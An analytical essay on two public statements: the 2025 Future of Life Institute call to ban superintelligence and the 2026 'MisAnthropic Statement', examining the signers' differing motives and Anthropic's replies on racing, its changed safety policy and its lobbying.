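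In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a one-sentence call to ban the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed the same letter, which seemed to surprise even the Future of Life Institute. Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were also among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, and the total later reached about 134,000.

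The call to prohibit superintelligence is an incompletely theorized agreement: it gives no reason for the prohibition, so each signer can supply their own. Someone with a flourishing-focused view might want time to make AI safe. Someone with a suffering-focused view might fear what a superintelligent system would do to other minds, and a religious conservative might object to building one at all.

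The signers would probably disagree about when to lift the prohibition. A system could be fully controllable and still run enormous numbers of programs that suffer, so a suffering-focused signer might object when the others thought the conditions had been met. The call also leaves open who would judge whether scientists agreed and how much public support would be enough.

Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) pointed out that Silicon Valley hadn't heeded the institute's 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month halt in AI training. The new call has not stopped the companies either. In November 2026 many of the institute's allies were still accusing them of racing to build superintelligence. This many signatures could make companies more willing to accept limits if the signatures seemed to make a law more likely. But so far the call has shown only that people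 from many camps will support a prohibition when they give up nothing by doing so.

### A statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the next evening, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

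The signers hold very different views. They include Thomas Metzinger, who proposed the moratorium on artificial consciousness, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationist movement. Tegmark and Casper, who helped write the Singapore documents, also signed. Anthropic researchers had contributed to both documents, so people can evidently agree with a company's staff about what to study while thinking the company is dangerous.

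These signers share more of a reason than those who signed the 2025 call. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance serves the greater good. Hutchinson suspects that concern about concentration of power unites a larger coalition than concern about extinction, and that seems to be right in this case.

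Advocates of a global pause and accelerationists who fear a single dominant company would disagree about what should happen next. If Anthropic abandoned its plans and a rival took the lead, the pause advocates would have gained almost nothing. The accelerationists might be quite satisfied, as long as several other companies carried on at full speed.

### Anthropic's side

According to Constantin, the organisers say Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning the public about it. They also accuse it of weakening its safety policy in February 2026, by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

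Anthropic's basic defence is that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September, disagreed with this reasoning. He said staff believe that no rival would act as responsibly, and that Anthropic therefore has the best chance of working out how to build such systems safely (Fortune, 2026). If they are right, a company that stopped would leave the work to less careful people.

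The same reasoning helps to explain the change in policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the old policy as saying that Anthropic would stop building if it thought it could no longer ensure that its tools were safe. As in the two-company example, Anthropic would lose far more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rivals. Its chief executive has since called for a common slowdown and for a law to enforce it. That is consistent with preferring joint limits to unilateral ones, but a company that simply wanted to win would also have reason to drop a promise that could hold it back.

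On the first charge, a company that sells shares must tell investors about serious risks, so the warnings in its prospectus don't show that it is insincere. On the third, Anthropic conceded in October that part of its draft AI bill, which would have overridden some state laws, was "not precise enough", and said it would rewrite that part.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who signed the statement, responds to the main defence. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one could do so more safely than the competition, but he thinks a company that takes on this responsibility must also do everything it can to change the circumstances that seem to force it to race. Amodei's calls for a slowdown at least partly answer this, but how well they do so depends on what Anthropic would give up to get a slowdown. Nobody can observe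 that until rivals or a government make a serious offer.

Another weakness in Anthropic's defence is that every leading laboratory can believe it is the most responsible one. If they all believe this, they will all keep racing, even though at most one of them can be right.

It is too early to know whether the statement will affect Anthropic's investors or staff. Signing it doesn't commit anyone to refuse the company's shares, turn down a job there or support a particular bill. Coxon gave up much more when he resigned two months before the statement appeared.

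The statement also gives Anthropic no specific step to take. The signers could have asked it to restore its commitment to pause, on condition that its rivals made the same commitment. The company would have found that easier to accept, and outsiders could have checked whether it kept its word. But the accelerationists would probably not have signed that version.
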